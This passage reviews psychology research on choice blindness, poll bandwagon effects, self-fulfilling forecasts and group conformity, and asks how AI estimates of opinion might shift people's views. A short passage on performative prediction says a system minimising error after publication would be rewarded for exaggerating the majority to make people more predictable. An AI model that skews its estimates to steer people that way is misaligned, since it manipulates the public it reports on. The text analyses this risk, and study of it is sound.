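In the money games, participants could always tell a machine's prediction from their own decision. Researchers at Lund University in Sweden have instead shown people a false answer and told them it was the one they gave. This is *false feedback*, and psychologists call the failure to notice it *choice blindness*. Petter Johansson and colleagues first demonstrated choice blindness in 2005. Participants chose which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, and the experimenter sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and often explained why they had preferred a face they had just rejected.

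### Altered surveys before a Swedish election

Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, used the method late in Sweden's 2010 election campaign, when a left-wing coalition faced a right-wing one. They recruited 162 volunteers, who marked their voting intention on a 100-millimetre line between the coalitions. The volunteers then rated their agreement with 12 statements on which the coalitions disagreed, such as whether petrol taxes should rise. For 113 of them, the procedure continued as follows:

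1. While the participant filled in the survey, the experimenter secretly filled in a second set of answers that favoured the other coalition.
2. The experimenter took the survey back and laid a notebook on it. The false answers, hidden under the notebook with glue on the back, stuck over the real ones.
3. The participant explained some of the answers, including altered ones, and could change any that looked wrong.
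4. Together, they added up the answers to see which coalition the participant favoured.
5. The participant explained this score and marked their voting intention again.

Suppose Marta rates a petrol tax rise at 80 out of 100. She gets the sheet back with a mark at 30, and the experimenter asks why she is against the tax.

Participants discussed about four altered answers each and corrected 22% of them. When correcting an answer, they said they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale, and only one person suspected a trick. For 92% of participants, the altered score contradicted their original position, and all of them accepted it as their own. They had watched the experimenter add it up from answers they had mostly let stand, which makes their acceptance less surprising. Their voting intentions moved 15.9 millimetres toward the false score on average, compared with 1.7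 in a control group whose answers were not altered.

Hall and colleagues conclude that up to 48% of participants were open to a change of coalition, whereas about 10% were undecided in polls. But the 48% includes about 18% who were undecided from the start (12% stayed undecided and 6% moved to a side), which is already more than in the polls. The false answers appear to have weakened an existing commitment in about 29% of participants, with about 10% switching sides and 19% becoming undecided. That is a lot for one conversation, but the researchers revealed the trick straight afterwards, so they couldn't tell how long the change would have lasted.

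### What remained after a week

In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues asked participants to rate 12 policy statements on a tablet, then go over four of their answers with an experimenter. The software had moved two of the four across the midpoint of the scale, to between 15 and 35 or between 65 and 85. Half the participants only read out each statement and their apparent position on it, while the other half also gave reasons. Everyone could tap "change" to correct an answer. The researchers didn't tell participants about the altered answers for a week.

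Participants rated the same statements again on paper a few minutes later and once more about a week later. The researchers ran the experiment twice.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 140 | 232 |
| Altered answers corrected | 48.4% | 50.4% |
| Shift toward the false answer after a few minutes (points out of 100) | 12.8 | 12.1 |
| Shift after a week | 4.6 | 7.3 |
| Accepted false answers: new rating across the midpoint after a few minutes | 73% | 67% |
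| The same after a week | 41% | 47% |
| Unaltered answers: new rating across the midpoint after a week | 12% | 17% |

The shifts in the table compare all altered answers, including those that people corrected, with unaltered ones. The software chose at random which statements to alter, so the comparison is fair. The original answers averaged about 25 points from the midpoint, and the false ones were about 25 points on the other side. People therefore moved about a quarter of the way toward the false answer at first, and 10 to 14% of the way after a week. The first figure is about as large as the effect of a displayed rating in the television experiments.

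Accepted answers shifted about 21 points more than corrected ones, a difference Strandberg and colleagues emphasise. But participants chose which answers to correct, and they were more confident about those, so the accepted answers probably included many opinions that would have varied more anyway.

The same problem affects their finding about giving reasons. When people accepted a false answer and only confirmed it, their rating moved about 20 points at first and was still about 10 points from the original after a week. When they also explained the answer, the difference was about 30 points at first and 20 after a week. The researchers conclude that arguing for a position makes people adopt it more fully.

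However, people who had to give reasons also corrected about 10 percentage points more of the false answers in each experiment, so the ones they still accepted may have been on issues where their opinions were weaker. Across all altered answers, giving reasons added only about 3 points to the shift, which could be due to chance. Asking for reasons may help some people catch an error while making others more committed to it.

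In the second experiment, the researchers also timed the explanations, which averaged 93 seconds. People who talked longer shifted more on answers they had corrected, but not on those they had accepted. This may be because some people started arguing for the false position before realising it wasn't theirs, which the researchers noticed informally.

### Who corrects a false answer

Strandberg, Hall and colleagues (2019), in *Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm*, looked for traits that protect people from accepting altered answers as their own. The 118 participants saw 347 altered answers in total and corrected 58.4% of them. Twenty-seven people corrected all three of theirs, and 15 corrected none.

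Only the extremity of the original answer clearly predicted a correction. Corrections were not clearly related to how important people said the issue was, how much they enjoyed thinking hard, how much they valued consistency or how interested they were in politics. With 118 people, the study could have missed modest effects. In the second 2018 experiment, people who did better on three puzzles with tempting wrong answers made more corrections, but political involvement again made no clear difference.

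People who corrected an answer rarely suspected the researchers. They said they had misunderstood something (37%), blamed the equipment (34%) or thought they had changed their mind (29%). Marta could likewise reject a false record of her view on free buses without learning that the system had made a mistake.

### Accepting a false score without changing sides

In *Depolarizing American voters*, Strandberg, Olson and colleagues (2020) used the paper trick to make people appear more moderate. Before the 2016 US election, 122 people in New York compared Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on 12 traits, such as experience and courage. For 69 of them, the experimenter moved most of the answers toward the middle. These participants corrected 12% of the altered answers they discussed, and 94% of them justified a score that described them as "open-minded".

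In an online version, the 498 participants corrected 41% of the altered answers. Clinton and Trump supporters justified the score about equally often (71% and 73%).

Neither experiment found a clear effect on people's overall opinion of the candidates. "Open-minded" is also a compliment, and people readily accept flattering descriptions of themselves, as they may accept vague AI summaries. Justifying a false answer doesn't prove that someone has adopted it, either. One man had rated Clinton as far more experienced than Trump. When he saw a nearly neutral mark, he explained that both were experienced in their own fields, which he could have said without changing his mind.

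In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) repeated the Swedish procedure in Buenos Aires a week before Argentina's 2015 presidential runoff. The 56 participants detected 40% of the altered answers they discussed, but none changed their vote. At the Swedish rate of 10%, five or six would have switched sides. Part of the difference may come from how the studies asked about voting, since the Argentine participants named a candidate while the Swedish participants marked a line, which can also register a small shift.

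Many Argentine participants said they felt strongly against voting for the other party, or that the survey had missed what mattered to them. In Sweden, about half of those who kept their voting intention cited their political identity or past votes. Falsely reporting people's answers to individual questions may therefore do little to change votes based on loyalty.

### Inferring an attitude from an answer

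The Lund researchers explain the shifts with *self-perception theory*, which the psychologist Daryl Bem developed in the 1960s. It holds that people work out their own attitudes partly as they would someone else's, by looking at what they have said and done. If Marta reads that she rated free buses at 25, she concludes that she must have reservations about them. When someone asks for her reasons, she comes up with the cost of parking. The next time she rates free buses, she remembers both the low rating and the reasons she gave.

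This can be rational. Marta only faintly remembers her first answer, and she has reason to trust the sheet of paper that contradicts it, because written answers rarely change on their own. Strandberg and colleagues suggest that people in this position weigh their memory against the written answer and settle somewhere in between.

Marta may also have changed her mind when she saw the false answer, in which case she isn't wrong about her current view. *Is choice blindness a case of self-ignorance?* (Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett, 2019) compares this interpretation with the one in which people are mistaken about what they chose. The experiments can't easily distinguish the two, because Marta would defend the false answer in both cases.

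One objection is that the method works only on weakly held opinions. The link with extremity and the Argentine results both support this. In an online version of the Argentine study, which 3,106 people completed, participants detected about 25% of altered answers when their original opinion was mild, and far more when it was strong. Rieznik and colleagues consider it almost impossible to trick people about their firmest views.

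*I once was blind* (McKay, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results even for religious beliefs, which are often firmly held, using questions such as whether there is life after death. Across three studies, many participants defended reversed answers, and their religious attitudes then moved toward the false answers by more than one standard deviation. Religious participants were no less likely than atheists to notice the reversals. Several of the researchers come from the Lund group, so this isn't an independent replication.

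### People who notice and say nothing

Another objection is that participants notice the error but play along. The best recent evidence for this is *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), in which researchers at the University of Tübingen showed 41 people pairs of photographs on a computer and asked which was more beautiful. The researchers sometimes presented the rejected photograph as the chosen one. Participants objected to 56% of the swaps. Once they knew about the swaps, they correctly identified 83% of those they had let pass.

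Participants' pupils also widened after a swap, a common sign of surprise, even when they didn't object. Some had assumed they had pressed the wrong key, and others thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. When the researchers showed photographs of faces to 23 other people, they found that these participants were much less likely to notice a swap without saying so, and could later identify only 29% of the swaps they had let pass.

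The Tübingen study didn't involve politics, but the Argentine data suggest something similar. In the online version, 816 people accepted both of their altered answers, and 60% of them were less confident in both altered answers than in both genuine ones, compared with about one in six expected by chance. They may have sensed that something was off without being sure enough to object.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to judge pairs of chatbot answers and swapped their recorded choices 200 times. People didn't object to 91% of the swaps, but nine who had never objected described the swaps afterwards, so not objecting is poor evidence that someone believes a false record.

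The shift a week later is the best evidence against the idea that people only play along. Someone who keeps quiet to avoid embarrassing an experimenter has little reason to repeat the false answer on a paper form days later. Most participants also believed the false answers were their own, so they couldn't easily guess which way the researchers expected them to move.

This makes politeness an unlikely explanation for the whole effect, but it doesn't rule out other social motives. People who had defended a position aloud may have wanted to stand by it when they returned to the same researchers. Strandberg and colleagues accept that this public commitment could explain part of the effect of giving reasons. A follow-up survey from an apparently unrelated organisation would reduce that pressure.

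Persistence also doesn't answer the objection about weak opinions. Someone with no firm view on how to run schools could easily remember their apparent answer for a week and repeat it. The Tübingen researchers suspect that people sometimes knowingly change their minds during the experiment and later forget their original choice. Their stated views would then have changed for a week or more, but perhaps only on questions where they never had a settled view.

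### The same position as a record or as a prediction

A wrong AI prediction and a false record of Marta's answer can show the same position on the scale, but she will probably react to them differently. She can dismiss the prediction as a bad guess, but to dismiss the record she has to conclude that she made a mistake or that the equipment failed.

A standard formula for combining two uncertain pieces of evidence shows how much this could matter. Let m be the typical error in Marta's memory of her own view, and r the typical error she expects in the displayed position. If the two errors are independent, she should move toward the display by this share of the distance:

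w = m² / (m² + r²)

Suppose she remembers her view as 75, give or take 10 points, and the screen shows 25. If she thinks the 25 is a record that could be off by about 5 points, w is 0.8 and she ends up at 35. If she thinks it is a prediction that could be off by about 20, w is 0.2 and she ends up at 65. These error sizes are invented, and people don't calculate like this, but the example shows why the shifts in the Lund experiments may be much larger than a labelled prediction would cause.

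People may correct false reports of their answers more often when the reports come from software. American participants corrected 12% of false answers on paper and 41% online, and Strandberg and colleagues think one reason may be that people know software makes mistakes. But the online participants were also told to check their answers, and they took part closer to the election.

The other hint comes from the online study in Argentina, which ended with something close to a labelled AI verdict. The researchers told participants that a "complex algorithm" had placed them closer to the candidate they did not plan to vote for, and added terms such as "machine learning" to make this sound scientific. Of the people whose answers had been altered, 5% then changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It is unclear from the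 article whether the control group also received the algorithm's verdict. If it did, the comparison measures only the effect of the altered answers. Either way, few people changed their vote after reading the verdict. But nobody changed their vote after the paper trick in Buenos Aires either, so the algorithm label may not explain why so few did here.

An experiment could test how much the label matters by showing people the same altered position either as a record of their answer or as a prediction of it. Participants would first rate a set of policies. Software would then choose a position on the opposite side of the midpoint from each participant's real answer and show it to one random group as "your answer" and to another as "an AI's prediction of your answer". A third group would see no position. Everyone would rate the policies again after a few minutes and after a week.

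The first two groups would need the same opportunity to object and the same request for reasons, since both can affect the result. The analysis should also count every altered answer, including the ones people rejected. If the record moved people by 12 points and the prediction by 11, the Lund findings would largely apply to AI predictions. If the prediction moved them by only 3 points, most of the effect would depend on people believing they had given the answer. Based on the spread of answers in the Lund experiments, about 200 people per group should be enough to detect the effect of a label that halves the immediate shift.

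A further group could see the position described as "an AI's summary of what you said in your interview". This is closer to the display by Fulay and colleagues, which places a prediction beside real excerpts from the person's interview. People may treat such a summary almost like a record, even when the model has inferred a view they never expressed.

Some systems could also accidentally present predictions as people's own answers. Chan and colleagues' system filled in survey answers for people, and Habermolt's agents write opinions on their users' behalf. Suppose a city website predicts that Marta opposes free buses, saves this in her profile, and shows it months later under "Your positions". She may be unable to tell that a model entered it. The prediction would work like the false answers in the Lund experiments. Designers can avoid this by storing people's own answers separately and labelling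 predictions wherever they appear.

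## Polls, forecasts and other displays of collective opinion

A poll figure shows Marta only how many other people share her view, but it can still change her answer. Political scientists call it a *bandwagon effect* when people move toward a position because it is popular, and an *underdog effect* when they move toward the less popular side. An AI estimate such as "62% of residents would support free buses" would look much like a poll result, so experiments with polls may suggest its likely effects.

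### Randomly chosen poll figures

Rothschild and Malhotra (2014), in *Are public opinion polls self-fulfilling prophecies?*, randomly varied the poll figures people saw. In late 2011, 234 Americans rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to vote for each of three policies in a referendum. After 15 questions on other subjects, they saw a figure for the percentage of Americans who supported each policy, described as an average of the best available polls. They then answered the referendum questions again. The figure was actually a random multiple of five between 20 and 80. The researchers gave participants the true figures at the end.

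After adjusting for first answers, people who saw 80% were about 8 points more supportive than people who saw 20%. This is a difference of 0.135 points per displayed point, compared with 0.17 to 0.35 for most of the studied effects of displayed film, television and joke ratings.

| Policy | Effect of showing 80% instead of 20% (points) | Standard error | First answers between 49 and 51 | Median guess of public support |
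|---|---|---|---|---|
| More free trade agreements | 13.5 | 4.3 | 20% | 50% |
| Fewer troops in Afghanistan | 6.3 | 4.2 | 14% | 71% |
| Public financing of elections | 3.5 | 4.3 | 15% | 35% |
| All three together | 8.1 | 2.3 | | |

The guesses in the last column come from a separate survey of 500 volunteers.

The effect was statistically significant only for free trade. Rothschild and Malhotra suggest that opinions on trade were easier to change because they didn't follow party lines, many people were undecided, and few knew what the public thought. They call these explanations "far from definitive". The differences between policies could also be due to chance, since the largest, between free trade and public financing, is 10 points with a standard error of about 6.

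There is better evidence that undecided people move more. According to the researchers' model, someone who first answered 50 would end up about 19 points higher after seeing 80% than after seeing 20%. The difference would be about 9 points for someone who first answered 25 or 75, and close to zero for someone who first answered 0 or 100.

### Why people moved

People might follow a majority because they want to fit in or be on the winning side. They might also treat popularity as evidence that a policy is good, or talk themselves into liking a result that seems inevitable. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and Malhotra and Rothschild list the question as unresolved in an article for the website Good Authority.

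Another possibility is that the number itself influenced people, whatever it referred to. Participants read a percentage and then entered their own answer on a scale with the same range. Someone who has just read "80" may enter a higher number without thinking about the majority, which psychologists call *anchoring*. Showing some people an unrelated percentage would test this.

A smaller majority can influence people more than a larger one. In *To Switch or Not To Switch*, Zhu, Huberman and Luon (2011) asked 433 people to choose between pairs of baby pictures or small sofas, then showed them some of the pairs again with invented figures for other people's preferences. When people chose again after a delay, they changed 32.5% of their choices, compared with 10.1% in a control group that saw no figures. They changed their minds most often when the majority against them was five or ten to one,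 and less often when it was twenty to one.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that near-unanimity may have provoked reactance. Participants may also have found it hard to believe that 95% of people preferred one of two similar sofas. Rothschild and Malhotra found no such decline, but their figures stopped at 80%.

### Whether the effect feeds on itself

If a poll raises support, the next poll will show a larger majority, which could raise support again. Arnesen, Johannesson and colleagues (2017), in *Do Polls Influence Opinions?*, tested for this loop in a Norwegian survey panel with 4,582 participants. Their software randomly assigned successive batches of 425 people to see a pie chart or nothing. Each chart showed the previous group's answers.

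The first chart used only 10 to 15 answers, which made an unrepresentative result more likely. It showed 40% agreement that Norway should accept more Syrian refugees. Agreement was 52% in the group that saw this chart and 61% in the next group, so opinion did not follow the low starting figure. Seeing a chart had no significant effect on average opinion in any round.

This is roughly what we would expect from the American result. If the first chart was 12 points too low, a pull of 0.135 points per point displayed would lower support by 1.6 points in the next group and by only 0.2 in the one after that. With about 210 people in each group, the standard error of the difference between them is about 5 points, so the experiment could easily have missed such a small effect. The absence of a growing error is more informative, since an error would grow only if each point on the display moved opinion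 by more than a point.

On mandatory measles vaccination, the first chart showed 93% agreement. People who saw the charts raised their estimates of how many others agreed, but their own support rose only slightly, and the increase was not significant. Support was already high, so it had little room to rise. Another analysis suggests that people who changed their estimate of others' views also changed their own. It assumes that nothing else affected both changes, which may be wrong because people who come to support a policy often assume that others do too.

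The charts also made people 25 to 29% less likely to choose "neither agree nor disagree" on both issues. The charts showed how many people agreed and disagreed, which may have made a neutral answer seem less acceptable. A display can therefore affect how people answer even when the average hardly changes.

Evidence from other studies is mixed. *Exploring the effects of polls on public opinion* (Toff, 2018) presents further evidence that media reports of policy preferences can strengthen the preferences they report, but only under certain conditions.

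### Forecasts that come true after publication

Even a small bandwagon effect raises a problem for forecasters, because publishing an accurate forecast can make it inaccurate. In 1954, Herbert Simon considered this problem for elections in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions*, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani considered it for economic forecasts in *The Predictability of Social Events*. All three concluded that a published forecast can still come true if people's reaction to it is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the outcome.

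Suppose 55% of residents support free buses when nobody publishes a forecast, and that publishing a figure p changes support to:

s(p) = 55 + 0.2(p − 50)

If the city publishes 55, support rises to 56 and the forecast is a point too low. To find a figure that comes true, we set s(p) equal to p, which gives 56.25. If the city publishes 56.25, support rises by 1.25 points and matches the forecast. With an underdog effect of the same strength, the 0.2 becomes −0.2, and the figure that comes true is about 54.2.

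Simon's general argument uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, but a graph shows why it works. The horizontal axis is the published figure and the vertical axis is the resulting support. A forecast comes true wherever the curve meets the diagonal line on which the two are equal. Support can't be below 0 or above 100, so the curve starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it. If the curve is continuous, it must meet the diagonal somewhere.

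If this condition isn't met, there may be no forecast that would come true. For example, support might become 52% after any forecast of 50% or less, because supporters rally, and 45% after any higher forecast, because they stay at home. Such a sharp jump is unlikely in a large city, where people would react at different forecast levels, but it is more plausible in a small committee.

When a bandwagon effect is strong, any of several forecasts can come true if published. If the 0.2 in the example were 1.2, and support could not go below 0 or above 100, forecasts of 0, 25 and 100 would each come true. The forecaster would partly decide the outcome by choosing which one to publish. The poll experiments suggest a much weaker effect. If the 0.2 were 0.135, the forecast that comes true would be 55.8, which differs from 55 by less than the sampling error of most polls.

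A forecaster would also need to know how people will react. The example assumes that a figure of 50% leaves opinion unchanged, which makes sense if residents already expect an even split. If they expect 71%, as people did for troop withdrawals, a published figure of 60% could disappoint them and lower support.

In practice, forecasters might find the right figure by trial and error. If the city publishes 55, then keeps polling and publishing each new result, it gets 56, 56.2 and 56.24, quickly approaching 56.25. With the underdog effect, the results alternate around 54.2 before settling there. With a reaction of 1.2, they climb from 55 to 61, then 68.2, and eventually reach 100.

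Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied the same process for machine learning in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts, as when a traffic forecast leads drivers to take a different road. They call a model *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data that its own predictions produce. In the earlier example, 56.25 is stable. They proved that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if people's reactions are weak enough and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. For a single published average scored by squared error, reactions are weak enough if opinion moves by less than one point for each one-point change in the forecast.

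A stable prediction doesn't always have the lowest error, because a model can also reduce its error by making people more predictable. Suppose the city measures its figure's error as the average squared distance from each resident's vote, counting yes as 100 and no as 0. The figure with the lowest error is then about 58.3, although publishing it produces only 56.7% support. That figure overstates support, but publishing it pushes residents further from an even split, which makes their individual votes easier to predict. The gain is tiny in this example, but a system that learns to minimise such an error after publication would be rewarded for exaggerating the majority.

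An ordinary poll has less of this problem because it describes what people thought when they answered. A report that 55% supported free buses last week remains true if support rises to 56% after publication. An AI estimate often has no date or sample, so readers may not know whether it describes current opinion, predicts a future vote or describes what people would think if they had never seen the estimate.

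### Correcting beliefs about opponents

Some displays try to correct mistaken beliefs about what other people think. *Self-Fulfilling Misperceptions of Public Polarization* (Douglas Ahler, 2014) found that Americans thought both liberals and conservatives were more extreme than they really were. In an experiment, people randomly assigned to learn the real average positions of both groups later gave policy opinions that were 8 to 13% more moderate.

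This could be assimilation to one's own side. If Marta learns that her allies are more moderate than she thought, she may move toward them without changing her view of her opponents. Participants saw both averages, so the experiment can't show which one mattered, but an experiment that showed people only one of them would.

Other corrections affect how people want to treat their opponents. *Correcting inaccurate metaperceptions reduces Americans' support for partisan violence* (Mernyk, Pink and colleagues, 2022) found that Democrats and Republicans greatly overestimated each other's support for political violence. Telling people the real figures reduced their own support by 34% in one experiment and their willingness to take part by 44% in another. Some of the effect remained about a month later. The experiments measured support for violence, so they don't show whether people's views on taxes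 or immigration changed.

A conversation can also challenge people's expectations. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) assigned people to chatbots that represented their own party or the opposing one and either agreed or disagreed with them on an issue. Most participants correctly recognised the chatbot's position, but the researchers suspect that its respectful tone made disagreement less obvious to some. A percentage is harder to misread in this way, but it doesn't show why people hold the view.

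An inaccurate AI estimate could have a similar effect to an accurate correction. Morris, Leff and Enns found that a model placed Democrats and Republicans too close to an even split. Showing people those estimates would make the parties seem more alike than they are. If people then moderated their views, the change might look like a success even though the estimates that prompted it were wrong.

### What people say in a group and what they think afterwards

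A person can go along with a group in public without changing their mind. *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives* (Lee and Lee, 2026), a study of how groups of AI agents influence people, calls this *compliance* and calls a change of belief *conversion*. *Political Chameleons* (Carlson and Settle) likewise describes political conformity as self-censorship to match a social norm rather than persuasion. A stated stance can reflect compliance or conversion, so researchers need to compare what people say in public with what they say in private.

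In June 2026, Cleone Mitsui and Yuta Kawamura of Osaka Metropolitan University published two experiments in *Computers in Human Behavior: Artificial Humans* on how people express political views in small group chats. Dolan's *People shift their political opinions to match the room* (2026) described the experiments in October, and Actu Alt Plus' *Chat de groupe* (2026) gives the details and figures.

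The 360 American participants imagined they had just started a new job and three colleagues had invited them to an informal chat. Participants knew from the start that the colleagues were AI agents. The agents consistently argued for either liberal or conservative positions. One would raise a topic, give an opinion and ask for the participant's. The topics were guns, immigration, abortion, compulsory childhood vaccination and teaching about gender in primary schools.

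GPT-5.2 then rated the position each participant had expressed, from −2 (very liberal) to +2 (very conservative). The average was +0.21 in conservative chats and −0.56 in liberal ones. In the second experiment, participants reported their ideology before the chat. Adjusted for this, the averages were +0.12 and −0.38.

The participants' own ideology explained 22% of the differences between them, and the chat's political leaning explained 4%. For two groups of equal size, 4% corresponds to a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations, roughly the same as in the autocomplete experiment with assistants slanted for and against social media.

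The ratings describe what people wrote, which could differ from what they believed. A newcomer who writes "I can see why you'd want that" may only be polite, but a model could rate the remark as partial agreement. Participants were also playing a role, so they may have written what they thought a new employee should say. On the other hand, people may adapt more to real colleagues, since no participant's career or friendships depended on pleasing the three AI agents.

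*Conformity in Groups* (Levitan and Verhulst, 2015) measured public and private answers separately. In the first study, 46 students answered 30 political questions privately on a computer. They then answered the same questions aloud after three other people, who were secretly working with the researchers, gave their answers without reasons. Finally, the students answered privately again.

When students' first answer differed from the group's average, they moved toward the average 57% of the time and away from it 7% of the time. In public, they typically moved about halfway. The correlation between their initial distance from the group and their movement toward it was 0.51 in public and 0.24 in private afterwards. Levitan and Verhulst conclude that some of the conformity was only public, but that students also changed their minds.

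Regression to the mean may account for some of this, although the researchers argue that randomly varying the group's position rules it out. Most possible group positions lie on the moderate side of an extreme first answer, so a student who returns to a more usual answer will often appear to move toward the group. This inflates both correlations, but about equally, so the drop from 0.51 to 0.24 is still good evidence that some of the public agreement was compliance.

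The best evidence for private change comes from comparing unanimous groups with divided ones, because the researchers assigned the type of group at random and kept the average position the same. Students were about 9 percentage points more likely to move toward a unanimous group in public than toward a divided one, and they were also more likely to have moved in private afterwards (p = 0.041). In a second experiment, conformity was considerably stronger when the other people were in the room than when their views came through a computer. Some of the private change lasted for weeks.

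This suggests that a figure shown on a policy website will usually influence people less than others in the same room would. If Marta's neighbours can see her vote beside the predicted majority, she may vote with the majority without agreeing with it.

### Live votes at a workshop in Taipei

Some public consultations show people one another's votes while they are still making up their minds. Yang and Bachmann (2025), in *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms*, studied such a display at a workshop on AI regulation in December 2024. vTaiwan, a project that brings citizens and officials together to discuss legislation, organised the workshop with the body that manages Taiwan's internet domains.

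Before the workshop, 104 people voted online on a set of statements, and the organisers used the results to pick five that divided opinion. At the workshop, 44 people rated these five from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), with the results displayed live. Moderators then invited people on different sides to explain their reasons, and everyone voted again.

Many participants changed their answers, including 53.1% on whether AI companies should disclose their algorithms and data and 30% on whether the market should deal with AI's effects on industry. The average answer on disclosure fell from −0.03 to −0.34. The largest reported shift was in the average answer on whether governments should stop AI from reinforcing stereotypes, which rose from −0.17 to 0.69.

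The displayed opinions were real, but no comparison group held the same discussion without the display. Some people would probably have changed their answers just because they voted twice. Participants had also chosen to take part, so they may have been unusually willing to reconsider.

The largest shift was on stereotypes, where the first vote leaned slightly toward disagreement and the second leaned clearly toward agreement. A simple bandwagon effect doesn't explain this, because if people had only followed the first result, the average should have stayed on the side of disagreement. The arguments are a more likely cause, although participants may also have followed the early second-round votes as they appeared on the screen.

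Yang and Bachmann warn that a live display may bias votes toward the prevailing opinion, and suggest that some votes be secret. An experiment could have every group hold the same discussion but randomly vary whether people see the first result and whether their second vote is secret. Asking people again in private would then show how much of the change in votes came from people actually changing their minds.

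### Putting an AI estimate in place of a poll

None of these experiments told people that a figure for public opinion came from AI. People might discount such a figure because nobody was interviewed, or trust it because the model seems to have information about everyone. Their reaction could also depend on the subject. They may readily believe an estimate about free buses but reject one about abortion, on which they have already seen many polls.

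The closest evidence comes from *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), in which people worked with AI agents to agree on shared descriptions. People were less willing to adopt an expression if they thought it came from AI. This resistance weakened and even reversed when agents made up a large share of the group, but people in those groups were the least satisfied with the result. They were therefore going along with the AI's wording more than being persuaded by it. But everyone in that task gains from agreeing on a description, while Marta gains nothing by sharing the majority's view on buses.

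Researchers could extend Rothschild and Malhotra's experiment by randomly varying the label as well as the figure. Some people would read that 70% support for a policy comes from a poll of 1,000 residents, and others that it is an AI estimate. Everyone would then say how many residents they think support the policy, which measures belief in the figure, and report their own view. Both questions are needed because a person might fully believe the AI estimate without changing their own view, or doubt it and still shift toward it because of anchoring. Judging by the precision of the original experiment, the researchers would need about 1,150 people per label, each answering on three policies, to reliably detect a label that halves the figure's effect on people's own views.

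The effect of a wrong estimate is also unclear. Suppose 55% of residents support free buses and the model estimates 75%. With the pull of 0.2 from the earlier example, support rises to 60%. If the city then polls residents and publishes the results, the error mostly disappears within a few rounds. If the city uses the model because it can't afford polls, the error may go uncorrected.

A later correction might not fully undo the effect. Rothschild and Malhotra told participants the true figures only after measuring their views, so their experiment can't show whether those views would have moved back. It also can't show the effect of repeated exposure, because participants saw each figure once.

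Errors about small groups may be especially hard to notice. National polls on major issues are common, but few people know what care workers in their city think about free buses. Suppose Marta, a care worker who supports free buses, reads on a website that only 35% of care workers agree with her, when the real figure is 65%. She may keep her view but stop mentioning it at work. If other care workers do the same, their silence will make the estimate seem right, and a model trained on what people say in public could repeat the error.
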